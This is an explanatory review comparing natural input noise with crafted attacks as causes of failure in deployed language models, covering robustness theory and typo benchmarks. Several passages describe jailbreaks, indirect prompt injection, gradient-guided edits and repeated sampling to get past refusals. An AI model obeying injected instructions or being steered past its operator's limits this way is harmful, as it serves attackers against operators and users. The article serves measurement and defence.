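# Natural input noise and crafted attacks as causes of failure in deployed language models

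## What counts as noise, an attack and a deployment failure

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and then produces text in reply to its input. Companies use these models in customer-service chats, search tools and coding assistants, and in agents, which are programs that take actions such as sending an email or issuing a refund. The input is often messier than the text in a test set because people misspell words, paste half a message and phrase things in their own way. A few people deliberately write text to make the system do something it should not. In both cases, robustness means that the system keeps working properly when its input varies.

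People who run or test a deployed language model need to know whether ordinary messy inputs or deliberate attacks cause more of its failures, how much weight a robustness test should give to each, and whether a defence against one helps with the other. The two are hard to compare directly because studies of one tend to leave out the other. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) tested typos and grammatical slips but excluded adversarial edits as worst cases that seldom occur in the real world. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), excludes inaccuracy and other failures outside adversarial use.

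### One customer message in several versions

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop: "You charged me twice for order 4471 on 3 May. Please refund the second payment." The shop's assistant might instead receive any of the following, where a slash marks a line break.

| Change | Text the model receives | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | You chraged me twice for order 4471 on 3 May. Plese refund the second payment. | Same as for the original |
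| Cut off halfway | You charged me twice for order 4471 on | Look up the order, or ask what the customer wants |
| Reworded | My card shows two payments for order 4471, both from 3 May. Can I have one back? | Same as for the original |
| Line breaks | You charged me twice / for order 4471 on / 3 May. Please refund / the second payment. | Same as for the original |

All four are natural input noise, meaning variation in the input that nobody introduced to cause a failure. The typos, the rewording and the line breaks are also meaning-preserving, because they change neither the correct answer nor the information needed to reach it. The cut-off message is not meaning-preserving, because the request itself is missing. A typo can also change the meaning. If the customer swaps two digits in the order number and types 4417, the error is no bigger than "chraged", but the message now concerns somebody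 else's order.

Researchers who use programs to imitate noise call each change a perturbation, and they face the same difficulty. One of Moradi and Samwald's edits turned "fluorescent" into "florescent", which readers can still understand. Another replaced "precious stone" with "valued rock", and a third inserted "not" into a question about the "red" planet. Moradi and Samwald warned that someone has to check word-level edits before using them, since the original label may no longer fit.

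The sender of a hostile message to the same assistant might claim an authority they lack, present an instruction as if it were shop policy, or set up a fiction in which the refund limit does not apply. This is a crafted attack, meaning input that someone chose or wrote to make the system misbehave. It may be long and strange, or it may look exactly like the first row of the table.

### Intent and selection

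Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) were early to make this point in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, which is mostly about image classifiers. Under the definition they adopted, what matters about an adversarial example is that an adversary supplied it. The example need not be special in itself or subtle. People who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match, for example, crop the picture or refilm a television screen to get past automatic matching, and their viewers put up with it. Someone attacking a shop's chat window has at least as much freedom and can usually type anything.

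A customer in a hurry types "chraged" in a sentence by accident. An attacker uses a script to try several thousand misspellings of the same sentence, finds that "chraged" makes the assistant skip a check, and sends that version. The two messages are identical, but the second is an attack because of the sender's intent, and it is dangerous because the attacker chose a misspelling that was already known to work.

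An attacker can repeat a request, discard the failed tries and keep the one that worked. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, consider a request that has a 1% chance of getting a forbidden answer on any single try. Over 392 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. If 392 customers each ran the same 1% risk once, about four of them would get a bad answer.

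Attackers can also do better than blind repetition by searching for damaging edits. *HotFlip*, an older method, chooses which piece of the input to swap by using the model's gradients, which measure how much each piece affects the output. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) contrasts edits chosen this way with the typing and scanning errors that, according to the paper, deployed inputs usually contain. Even among innocent paraphrases, the most damaging one is hard to guess without a search, because *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) found that the wording on which a model does worst is often specific to that model.

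Intent and selection do not always go together. A crude hostile message, typed once, involves no search. A customer who rewords a question until the assistant understands it is selecting inputs, but wants the system to work. In these cases, intent decides the classification. Logs seldom record intent, so anyone who counts attacks has to infer it from the content or from signs of a search, such as hundreds of near-identical messages from one account.

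An analogy from Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, shows why the distinction matters for defences. A checksum is a short number computed from a message and sent with it. If static on the line corrupts the message, the receiver's own calculation no longer matches the checksum, which reveals the error. An adversary who alters the message can recompute the checksum, so detecting the change requires a code that depends on a secret key. Experiments are needed to show whether defences for language models divide as cleanly, and Lin and colleagues expect some techniques for general robustness to help against both noise and attacks.

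### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and the two kinds of robustness

A jailbreak is user input crafted to make a model produce output that its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator did not intend. The text may come from the user or from a web page or document that the model reads while working. Security researchers call the second case indirect prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of these weaknesses to the design of language models, which receive data and instructions through the same channel, so an attacker can put instructions where the operator expects data. They define prompt injection as an attack, while the security organisation OWASP uses a wider definition that does not require an attacker.

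For robustness, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, give the standard formulas. Write x for an input, y for its correct answer, h for the model and ℓ for the loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Let δ be a change to the input. Then

$$\text{average-case risk} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim r}\big[\ell(h(x+\delta),y)\big]$$

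$$\text{worst-case risk} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sup_{\delta \in \Delta}\ell(h(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

The first line uses a change drawn at random from a distribution r, while the second uses the most damaging change in an allowed set Δ, however rare it is. Robey and colleagues tested their ideas on images, but for text, x+δ can be read as the message after an edit. Average-case robustness is how often a system stays correct when inputs vary at random or in the ways users vary them, and worst-case robustness is whether it stays correct on the most damaging variation an attacker can find within stated limits.

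Suppose the refund message has 1,000 possible one-typo versions and the assistant mishandles three of them. If all are equally likely, the average-case risk for that message is 0.003 and the worst-case risk is 1. Robey and colleagues propose a measure in between, under which a message passes if failures make up no more than a chosen share of the possible changes. With that share set at 1%, the refund message passes because only 0.3% of its versions fail.

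Some robustness measures ignore correctness. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes resistance to the worst attack from stability, which is how little the output distribution changes under small input changes. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, estimate how likely a chance input change is to alter a prediction, whether or not the original prediction was right. An assistant that wrongly refuses the refund in every version of the message is perfectly stable. Here, prompt sensitivity means how much correctness changes between wordings or formats of the same task.

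### Attack success rates

In published studies, an attack success rate is usually the share of goals that an attacker reaches, rather than the share of attacks that work, and studies differ in how many tries they allow per goal, as Chouldechova and colleagues show. They examine one comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2, an older open model, with reported rates of 89% and 31%. The first method had 392 sampled answers per request in which to succeed, while the second had one. In their own experiment on a smaller version of the model, they sent 160 requests with no attack wording, 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best jailbreak in the study they were checking had a reported rate of 88%, though a slightly different judge had scored it.

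The judge, often another language model, also makes errors. In a worked example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. If the judge makes more false alarms than misses on one system and the reverse on the other, the expected measured rates are 60% and 46%.

An error rate for typos normally counts wrong answers per message. Comparing errors on 2% of misspelled messages with success on 89% of attack goals therefore mixes different units, and the gap between the two figures is weak evidence of which problem is larger.

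### From a lower score to a deployment failure

A deployment failure is a wrong, harmful or unauthorised output or action by a system in real use. Benchmarks do not measure such failures. When Moradi and Samwald put common misspellings into a question-sorting test, the score of BERT, a language model from 2018, fell from 90.4 to 58.4. This large drop shows that BERT was sensitive to misspellings, but it does not show how often a deployed system would fail, because the experimenters decided how many questions to misspell and nobody acted on the output. A live system may also prevent or catch errors with a spelling corrector, a follow-up question, or a member of staff who approves refunds.

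Successful laboratory attacks call for the same caution. One widely used set of "harmful" requests included a question about how adult websites run paid subscriptions. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the set's ten requests on political activities and judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case and clearly would not in two. The other seven were borderline.

Using test results to compare causes of failure requires four quantities: how often a type of input arrives (its exposure), how often it causes a failure, how much harm each failure does, and how likely anyone is to notice. Models also fail on clean messages, so the failures caused by typos are only those beyond what the same messages would have produced if spelled correctly. The figures below, all invented except the 12%, show how the four quantities interact in one month at one shop.

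| | Messages with typos | Attack messages |
|---|---|---|
| Arrivals | 200,000 | 2,000 |
| Share causing a failure | 0.1% | 2% |
| Failures | 200 | 40 |
| Cost per failure | £5 | £500 |
| Total cost | £1,000 | £20,000 |
| Share that someone notices | 12% | 90% |
| Failures on record | 24 | 36 |

In this shop, typos cause five times as many failures as attacks do, but attacks cost twenty times as much, and the shop's records make attacks look like the more common problem. A claim that one cause "matters more" means little unless the writer states which row it refers to.

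The 12% comes from *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), which used a language model to annotate 100,000 English conversations that people had with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. The model found at least one failure in 62,557 of them. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign that anything had gone wrong. The failure was visible in 12%, and the rest were mixed. Four newer models answered 2,000 of the same opening messages and failed less than 10% of the time, compared with 41.7% for the original answers, but most of their failures were still invisible.

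The figure is a rough guide to how much noise damage goes unseen. It covers failures from every cause and does not count typos or lost text separately. Many of the conversations had only one message from the user, who therefore had no chance to complain. Among longer conversations, the invisible share was 50%. Potts and Sudhof left out conversations tagged as adversarial, so the study has no matching figure for attacks.

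### Borderline cases

Sometimes a document contains instructions that nobody aimed at the model. The software developer Simon Willison described such a case in June 2024. A retrieval system, which finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt with the user's question, had fetched part of the manual for a command-line tool. The passage included a sample chat in which a model gushes about snacks to a "dear human", and text of this sort changed the answer the user got. Willison called it an accidental indirect prompt injection attack. Nobody meant to cause a failure, so by intent it belongs with natural noise. Attackers use the same mechanism, though, so a defence that keeps instructions separate from data ought to help in both cases.

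Dialect and second-language writing also count as natural input noise, though "noise" is a poor word for them. Moradi and Samwald treat "What do a barometer measure?" as a common error to simulate, but in some varieties of English, verb forms that a textbook marks as wrong are regular grammar. A speaker's grammar also appears in message after message, while typos are spread across users more or less by chance. If a model handles that grammar poorly, the same people will see repeated failures, and an average over all users will hide them.

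Some people use a model to harm someone else. If a fraudster asks for a polite payment reminder and sends it to victims, the model has done what the user asked and nobody has attacked it. If the fraudster instead crafts a prompt to get round a refusal, Vassilev and colleagues call that misuse enablement and count it as an attack, because it defeats restrictions that the system's owner imposed. Lin and colleagues concede that misuse is hard to assign to either side. The workable test for counting failures is whether someone crafted the input to make the system break its own rules. Harm done with output that the system was free to give belongs in a separate count.

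## Theory: how chance errors and worst-case errors are related

If a model fails on three of the 1,000 possible typos in a refund message, its average-case risk on that message is 0.003 and its worst-case risk is 1. Researchers worked out why the two risks differ, and when they rise and fall together, mostly by studying image classifiers, where the mathematics is simpler. A picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high, with three colour values per pixel, is a list of 150,528 numbers, so a mathematician can treat it as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Changing the picture moves the point, and the distance it moves measures the size of the change. A boundary in that space separates the pictures the classifier labels correctly from those it gets wrong.

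### Why random noise misses a nearby error

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, compared moving a picture straight to the nearest point on the boundary, as an attacker does, with moving it in a random direction, as noise does. They proved that if the boundary is nearly flat, random noise in n dimensions usually has to be about √n times as large as the attacker's change to flip the label. For the picture above, √n is about 388. Almost every random direction in a space with that many dimensions runs nearly parallel to the boundary, so even very large noise can bring the picture hardly any closer to an error.

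Even partial control helps an attacker. If the attacker can work only within q dimensions picked at random, the factor falls from √n to √(n/q), so an attacker who controls 1% of the dimensions needs a change only ten times the smallest possible one. Fawzi and colleagues illustrated this by hiding a faint pattern made of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in a photograph. People could not see the difference, but the classifier labelled the altered photograph a pineapple.

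In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) started with a classifier's known error rate on noisy pictures and asked how far away its nearest error should be.

Suppose that the classifier labels the clean picture correctly and that the boundary is perfectly flat, at distance d. Everything beyond it is an error, and a region of this shape is a half-space. Now add Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, with scale s (its standard deviation) to each of the n numbers independently. Call the whole change δ, and let u be the direction of length 1 that points straight at the boundary. The noisy picture is an error only if the part of δ along u is longer than d. That part is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian values, and the squares of the weights add up to 1, so it is also Gaussian with scale s, however many dimensions there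 are. The error rate m is therefore

$$m = P(u\cdot\delta > d) = 1-\Phi(d/s) = \Phi(-d/s)$$

where Φ(z), the normal cumulative distribution function (CDF), is the probability that a standard bell-curve value falls below z. Solving for d gives

$$d = -s\,\Phi^{-1}(m)$$

For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error lies about 2.33s from the clean picture. The squared length of the noise is the sum of n squares that each average s², so the noise typically has a much greater length of s√n, or about 388s. A classifier that labels 99% of these noisy pictures correctly still has an error about 167 times closer to the clean picture than a typical noisy picture is.

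The gap comes from the number of dimensions. In three dimensions, typical noise has length 1.73s, which is less than the distance to the nearest error. The small images in CIFAR-10, a standard test set, have 3,072 dimensions, and Ford and colleagues estimate that typical noise there is more than 20 times as long as the distance to the nearest error.

### How well a flat boundary describes real classifiers

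Fawzi and colleagues tested their formula on four image networks, using 1,000 pictures for each. The average measured ratio was within 10% of the prediction, even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the dimensions. These averages support the formula less directly for fully random noise, which corresponds to control of a single dimension, because the theorem requires a far flatter boundary in that case.

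Ford and colleagues also found a good fit. They searched for the nearest error with a gradient-based attack, and most test pictures fell close to the line that the half-space formula predicts. In one example, noise with a typical length of 31 made the classifier label a photograph of a panda "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. At that rate, the formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. An attack that could aim for any wrong label found an error at 0.024. This does not contradict the prediction, which covered only poodle errors, but anyone who measures a single type of chance error could badly underestimate how close the nearest error of any type is.

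The formula can also fail completely if the boundary curves. Suppose a classifier makes an error exactly when the noise is longer than some fixed length, whatever its direction. In 150,528 dimensions, nearly all noise lengths are close to 388s, and the longest 1% start at about 390s. With the cutoff there, the classifier has the same 1% error rate as before, but its nearest error is about 390s from the clean picture instead of 2.33s. An error rate under noise therefore does not prove that there is an error close to the clean input.

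Ford and colleagues use a classical theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, to limit how far a typical noisy picture can be from an error. The theorem holds for an error region of any shape. If the error rate m is below one half, at least half of all noisy pictures lie within −sΦ⁻¹(m) of an error. In the example with the curved boundary, a typical noisy picture is about 1.6s from an error, inside the limit of 2.33s.

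Scher and Trügler showed that an input's distance from its nearest error doesn't determine its chance of failing under noise. With a curved boundary, two inputs at the same distance can have different chances of failing because the wrong region wraps around one of them. Inputs with the same chance of failing can also be at very different distances from their nearest errors. On two small datasets, with 10,000 noisy copies of each test input, ranking the inputs by distance and by chance of failure gave partly different orders. A tester therefore can't identify the messages most likely to fail in ordinary use just by finding the ones that are easiest to attack.

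### What changes with text

Text has no direct equivalent of Gaussian noise. No message lies halfway between "refund" and "refuse", and researchers have no agreed measure of distance between messages. Counting changed characters works poorly, because a harmless typo and a wrong order number can change the same number of characters. Researchers have used rules of thumb instead, and *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) lists several, including flipping a character, changing a word's number or gender, and replacing words with synonyms.

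Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that limiting an attack's distance from the original input loses much of its purpose for jailbreaks. Image researchers limit the change because a classifier that answers "dog" is correct if the cat in the image has been replaced with a dog. A forbidden answer is a failure whatever the prompt was, so the attacker has no reason to stay close to an innocent message.

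Some of this geometry also holds for discrete inputs. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) studied equally likely strings of n bits. They proved that if any classifier is wrong on 1% of long strings, an adversary can raise its error rate to 50% by changing at most about 1.17√n bits of each string. For 10,000 bits that is 117 changes, whereas two random strings differ in about 5,000 places. The constant is essentially half the 2.33 in the half-space formula, because a random bit has a standard deviation of ½. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) extends the argument to other spaces in which most points lie close to any sizeable region. However, customers do not write uniformly random strings, and Diochnos and colleagues say that their bounds do not cover the distributions that produce images, voices or other practical data.

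Counting possible edits relates chance errors to worst-case errors without any measure of distance. A message of 500 letters has 500 × 25 = 12,500 possible one-letter substitutions. If 0.1% of them flip the assistant's answer, a customer who makes one at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a failure. An attacker has about 12 such substitutions to find, and would need about 960 tries on average to reach the first by testing substitutions in random order. There are about 78 million versions of the message with two substitutions, and if 0.1% of those also flip the answer, the attacker has about 78,000 to find.

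A good search needs fewer tries than that, because some edits are more likely to cause errors than others. In all six models in *How Perturbations Propagate*, HotFlip's edits did more damage on average than random swaps at the same positions.

### Repeated tries and many users

Suppose that each try has a chance p of success and that the tries are independent. All k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

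$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With p = 0.001, an attacker has about a 10% chance of success within 100 tries and a 63% chance within 1,000.

If N ordinary users each send one message with the same probability p of failure, the expected number of failures is Np. With p = 0.001, a million users would have about 1,000 failures, each in a different conversation. Most of the people affected will never see the problem again. An attacker can reuse a wording that worked or pass it on, so the same value of p leads to quite different patterns of harm for ordinary use and for attacks. How serious each pattern is depends on the consequences of a failure.

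The formula also applies to users as a group. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) give each query i its own failure chance pᵢ, so the probability of at least one failure is 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ). A fault that affects one message in 100,000 has a 1% chance of turning up in a test of 1,000 messages but is almost certain to turn up among a million. Jones and colleagues also found that much of the risk often sits in the few queries with the highest failure chances, so a small test that misses those queries will look reassuring.

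Independence is a strong assumption, and it fails in several ways. If the operator has set the model to give the same answer to the same input every time, an exact repeat of a failed message will fail again. If the attacker instead works through the 12,500 substitutions without repeating any, and 12 of them work, success is certain by try 12,489. Attackers also raise p as they learn from refusals, while an operator lowers it by blocking the account or fixing the fault.

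Another problem is that p varies between targets. Suppose that 1% of forbidden requests have a 10% chance of success per try and the other 99% never succeed. The average is still 0.1%, so a million single tries spread over the requests produce about 1,000 successes. But 1,000 tries at each request will succeed on only 1% of the requests, whereas the formula with p = 0.001 gives 63%. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found a milder form of this effect in jailbreak data. Success on each request followed the formula, but for most models the average over all requests rose much more slowly, because some requests had a tiny chance of success per try.

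Failures among ordinary users also cluster, for instance by dialect, and a fault in one common phrasing affects everyone who uses it. The average number of failures is still Np.

### Whether fewer noise errors make attacks harder

An attacker can send anything that a customer can, including any ordinary typo that makes the assistant fail. A system therefore cannot be fully robust in the worst case while it still makes errors on noise of the same kind. The claim that reducing noise errors also makes attacks harder needs more assumptions. The half-space formula supports it, but how much harder attacks become depends heavily on the method of attack. The table below assumes 150,528 dimensions, as before.

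| Error rate under noise | Distance to nearest error | Typical noise length ÷ that distance | Average number of blind tries until a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33s | 167 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 3.09s | 126 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 3.72s | 104 | 10,000 |
| 0.0001% | 4.75s | 82 | 1,000,000 |

From the top row to the bottom row, the developer cuts noise errors by a factor of 10,000. An attacker who tries random changes then needs 10,000 times as many of them, but one who can follow gradients to the boundary must change the input only about twice as much.

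Ford and colleagues' training experiments changed errors in the direction the formula predicts. Training image classifiers on noisy pictures improved their tolerance of noise and, more modestly, their resistance to attack. Adversarial training, which uses attack examples as training data, also improved both, with a larger effect on the distance to the nearest error. Several published defences that other researchers had already broken also failed to improve performance under Gaussian noise, so a noise test is an easy way to catch some defences that do not work.

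The link weakened when the noise was of a different type. Under the most severe contrast change, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier was right 85.7% of the time, compared with 55.3% for an adversarially trained one and 19.4% for one trained on mild Gaussian noise. Under Gaussian noise, a handwritten-digit classifier resistant to small attacks was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary one. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a decision boundary that is far from flat.

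Randomised smoothing turns good performance under noise into a guarantee. It runs the classifier on many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that if 99% of the noisy copies would get one label and 1% another, no change shorter than 2.33s can alter the result. This is the same distance as for a half-space, which is the worst case for the vote. The guarantee does not cover a single run of the classifier on the plain input. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) adapts the idea to text by treating the attacker's best move as a knapsack problem, in which the goal is to fit the most value into a limited budget. The method still requires a stated limit on how far the attacker may change the prompt.

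*Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) notes that smoothing needs several runs of the model for each prompt, and that the vote can be no better than the model's ordinary performance on noisy prompts. The paper also reports that small random changes to a prompt often push a language model's internal outputs in a consistent direction, so the average output for noisy prompts differs from the output for the clean one. Its own method, which needs less computation than smoothing, subtracts a correction from the output scores. This reduced the resulting errors on some tasks but not all.

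This kind of repair can reduce noise errors without making the system harder to attack. Suppose an assistant approves a refund when a score is above zero, and typos lower the score by 0.3 on average. Lowering the threshold to −0.3 offsets this drop for valid requests with typos, but a fraudster whose request scores below the new threshold then needs to raise the score by 0.3 less to get it approved. Zhou and colleagues' certificates cover only random changes, so they place no limit on what a deliberate search could find.

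The inference is safest when the noise and the attacks use the same set of changes. Language models read text in chunks called tokens, and the same sentence can be split into tokens in many ways. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* that training on randomly chosen splits made models more robust to both random and adversarial changes.

Real users' typos include far fewer kinds of edits than an attacker can try. Suppose that ten of the 12 working edits in the 500-letter message replace a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, and the other two use a letter from the far side. A developer who trains the model on common typing slips could fix the ten, and customers would hardly ever see the failure again, but an attacker could still use the other two. Such training also doesn't address a jailbreak in fluent, correctly spelled prose,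 which contains no noise, and by making the model better at reading misspelled requests, it may make it better at reading forbidden ones too.

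## Benchmark experiments with typos, formatting and paraphrase

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Researchers measure the effect of noise by changing the spelling, layout or wording of the questions and comparing a model's scores on the original and changed versions. The difference in scores depends on how much noise they add and how they grade the answers.

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested programs that translated talks from French, German and Czech into English. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. When they replaced one letter in every German word with a neighbour on the keyboard, the score of the Nematus system fell from 34.2 to 0.6. When they instead replaced about 40% of the German words with real mistakes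 collected from Wikipedia edits and language learners' writing, Nematus scored 10.7. Google Translate's score fell from 38.7 to 18.6 on the same kind of errors, and correcting the text first with Google's spelling checker raised it only to 25.0.

Six years later, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the layout of prompts. They varied capital letters, spacing, line breaks, the punctuation after labels such as "Passage", and the numbering of answer options. With ten layouts for each of 53 tasks, the median gap between the best and worst layout was 7.5 percentage points. The largest gap was 76 points, on the open model LLaMA-2-13B. With 320 sampled layouts, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points and a largest gap of 56. Each figure compares the best layout with the worst, so a user with an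 average layout loses less than the full gap.

Recent models cope much better with bad spelling. In a 2026 test that gave each word a 50% chance of a typo, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 lost 4.3 points on multiple-choice questions. Nematus had lost nearly all of its translation score, although the tasks are too different for an exact comparison. Researchers have also started to debate how much of the layout effect was real, because strict scoring can mark a correct answer wrong.

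### Brittlebench

The 2026 test comes from Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, a project led from Meta. Their software applies 15 kinds of change to existing benchmarks, in four groups:

- Word-level changes are typos, missing small words such as "of", split words, merged words, spaces around punctuation, and runs of extra spaces.
- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
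- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory restatement.
- Paraphrasing uses the model GPT-4o to replace words, rearrange the grammar, or reword the question freely.

To test whether the changes preserved meaning, Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 check 2,400 questions altered by the four riskiest types of change (typos, missing words, merges and splits). It flagged five, including cases with a broken "greater than" and a missing "of" or "to" between two quantities. Three human experts labelled a smaller sample, and GPT-5 agreed with them 94% of the time. This is a better check than most such studies report, but the experts saw the original beside the altered version, which makes the altered question easier for them to understand than for a model that sees only that version.

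They ran all the main models on six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU (a broad range of school and university subjects), ARC (science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA (maths), LogiQA (logic) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The table gives selected models' accuracy on the original questions and the points they lost in each group.

| Model | Accuracy on clean questions | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
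|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Each loss in the table comes from the most damaging change in its group, so the table overstates the effect of a typical change. For Claude Opus 4.5, the worst word-level change was inserting runs of up to ten spaces at random places, which few people type. Missing small words lowered its score by 4.6 points, typos by 4.3, merged words and split words by 1.9 each, and spaces around punctuation by 0.2. On average, the six word-level changes lowered the score by 3.2 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.5 for GPT-5.

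GPT-5 ran with minimal internal reasoning, so its row gives little evidence of how it performs with more. The averages also cover only six benchmarks. Resampling those six gives 95% intervals of 4.1 to 17.2 points for GPT-5's word-level loss and 4.2 to 10.1 for Claude's, which overlap too much to establish that Claude is more robust.

Romanou and colleagues ran two more benchmarks, which require longer answers, only on Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. In HumanEval, models write short computer programs, which are run to see if they work. Word-level changes cut Qwen's score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models copied the damage into their code, writing "numbe r" where the program needed "number". A human reader would ignore the stray space, but it stops the program from running. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, padding cut Qwen's score from 65.1% to 20.5% but Llama's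 only from 53.8% to 49.2%. Augmentation raised Llama's score by 11.8 points.

Inputs often contain more than one kind of noise. When Romanou and colleagues applied two changes in succession to MMLU questions, Qwen3 8B's accuracy fell by up to about 45%, far more than with either change alone. The order of the changes also affected the result.

A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. This figure counts even a single swap, and the two 70B Llama models were less than two points apart on clean questions. Rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical, is more informative. Typos left the order mostly intact, with an average correlation of 0.82. Padding changed it considerably more, with averages of 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for line breaks.

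### How much of the variation comes from wording

A model may fail because a question is hard for it or because a particular version of the question trips it up. Romanou and colleagues separate the two with a standard result in statistics, the law of total variance. Let Y be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, let D stand for the question and let P stand for the version of the prompt. Then

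$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y\mid D]\big)}_{\text{item variance}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y\mid D)\big]}_{\text{prompt variance}}$$

The first term measures how much the average score differs from question to question. The second measures how much the result varies between versions of the same question. Brittleness is the second term divided by the total.

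Suppose a model answers three questions, each in four wordings.

| Question | Right answers out of four | Average | Variance across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three averages have a mean of 0.5, so the item variance is (0.25 + 0 + 0.25)/3, or 0.167. The prompt variance is (0 + 0.25 + 0)/3, or 0.083. The two sum to 0.25, so the brittleness is 0.083/0.25, or one third.

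The prompt accounted for about half the variance in most of the open models, and for a lower share, though still above a quarter, in the commercial models. MMLU and GPQA had the highest shares of the benchmarks, at over half.

These shares are upper limits, because Romanou and colleagues ran each version of each question only once. If the model were guessing on question B, with the same 50% chance of being right whatever the wording, the formula would still assign 0.083 to the prompt. Only repeated runs of the same wording could separate the effect of wording from guessing.

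A model can also have a high share when users see few failures. For example, a model might answer 99 questions correctly in all four wordings and a hundredth correctly in only two. It would be right 99.5% of the time, but its brittleness would be about one half because the total variance is so small. The number of points lost is more useful to someone who runs a deployed system.

### Typos modelled on real typing

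Letters changed at random produce misspellings that people seldom make. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, wrote a program called MulTypo that imitates slips on a physical keyboard in 12 languages. It favours longer words, choosing each with a probability proportional to the square root of its length, and tends to place the error in the middle or towards the end. It then makes one of four errors:

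- It replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key.
- It inserts an extra letter.
- It leaves a letter out.
- It swaps two adjacent letters, but only if a touch typist would use different hands for them.

After each typo, the program halves the chance of choosing the same word again. It never changes numbers, written as digits or words, so prices and quantities in maths problems stay the same.

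Zhao and colleagues tested whether MulTypo's errors looked human by asking at least 15 people per language to judge sentences with errors from MulTypo or from a simpler program that ignored keyboard layout. In English, people rated an average of 10.0 out of 15 MulTypo sentences as natural, compared with 4.8 out of 15 from the simpler program. MulTypo did better in every language except Arabic.

The maths results depended heavily on which program produced the typos. With typos in 40% of words, a small Gemma model from Google scored 42.7% on maths problems with MulTypo's errors, 36.2% with errors taken from Wikipedia's edit history and 26.0% with errors from the simpler program. On reading comprehension, the three scores were within two points of each other. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models' training text already contained realistic typos. The Wikipedia set also includes some substitutions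 that change a word's meaning, which would make it look more harmful than typing slips are.

Zhao and colleagues then tested 18 open models, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, on five tasks. Typos had the least effect on judging whether one sentence follows from another, where the Qwen models' scores barely moved with typos in 10% of words. At the same typo rate, their reading comprehension scores fell from just over 50% to about 45%. Maths scores fell most at higher typo rates. With typos in 40% of words, the Gemma models trained to follow instructions dropped from about 48% to 33%. Training models to follow instructions raised their scores on clean text but did not make them more tolerant of typos, and neither did adding more worked examples to the prompt.

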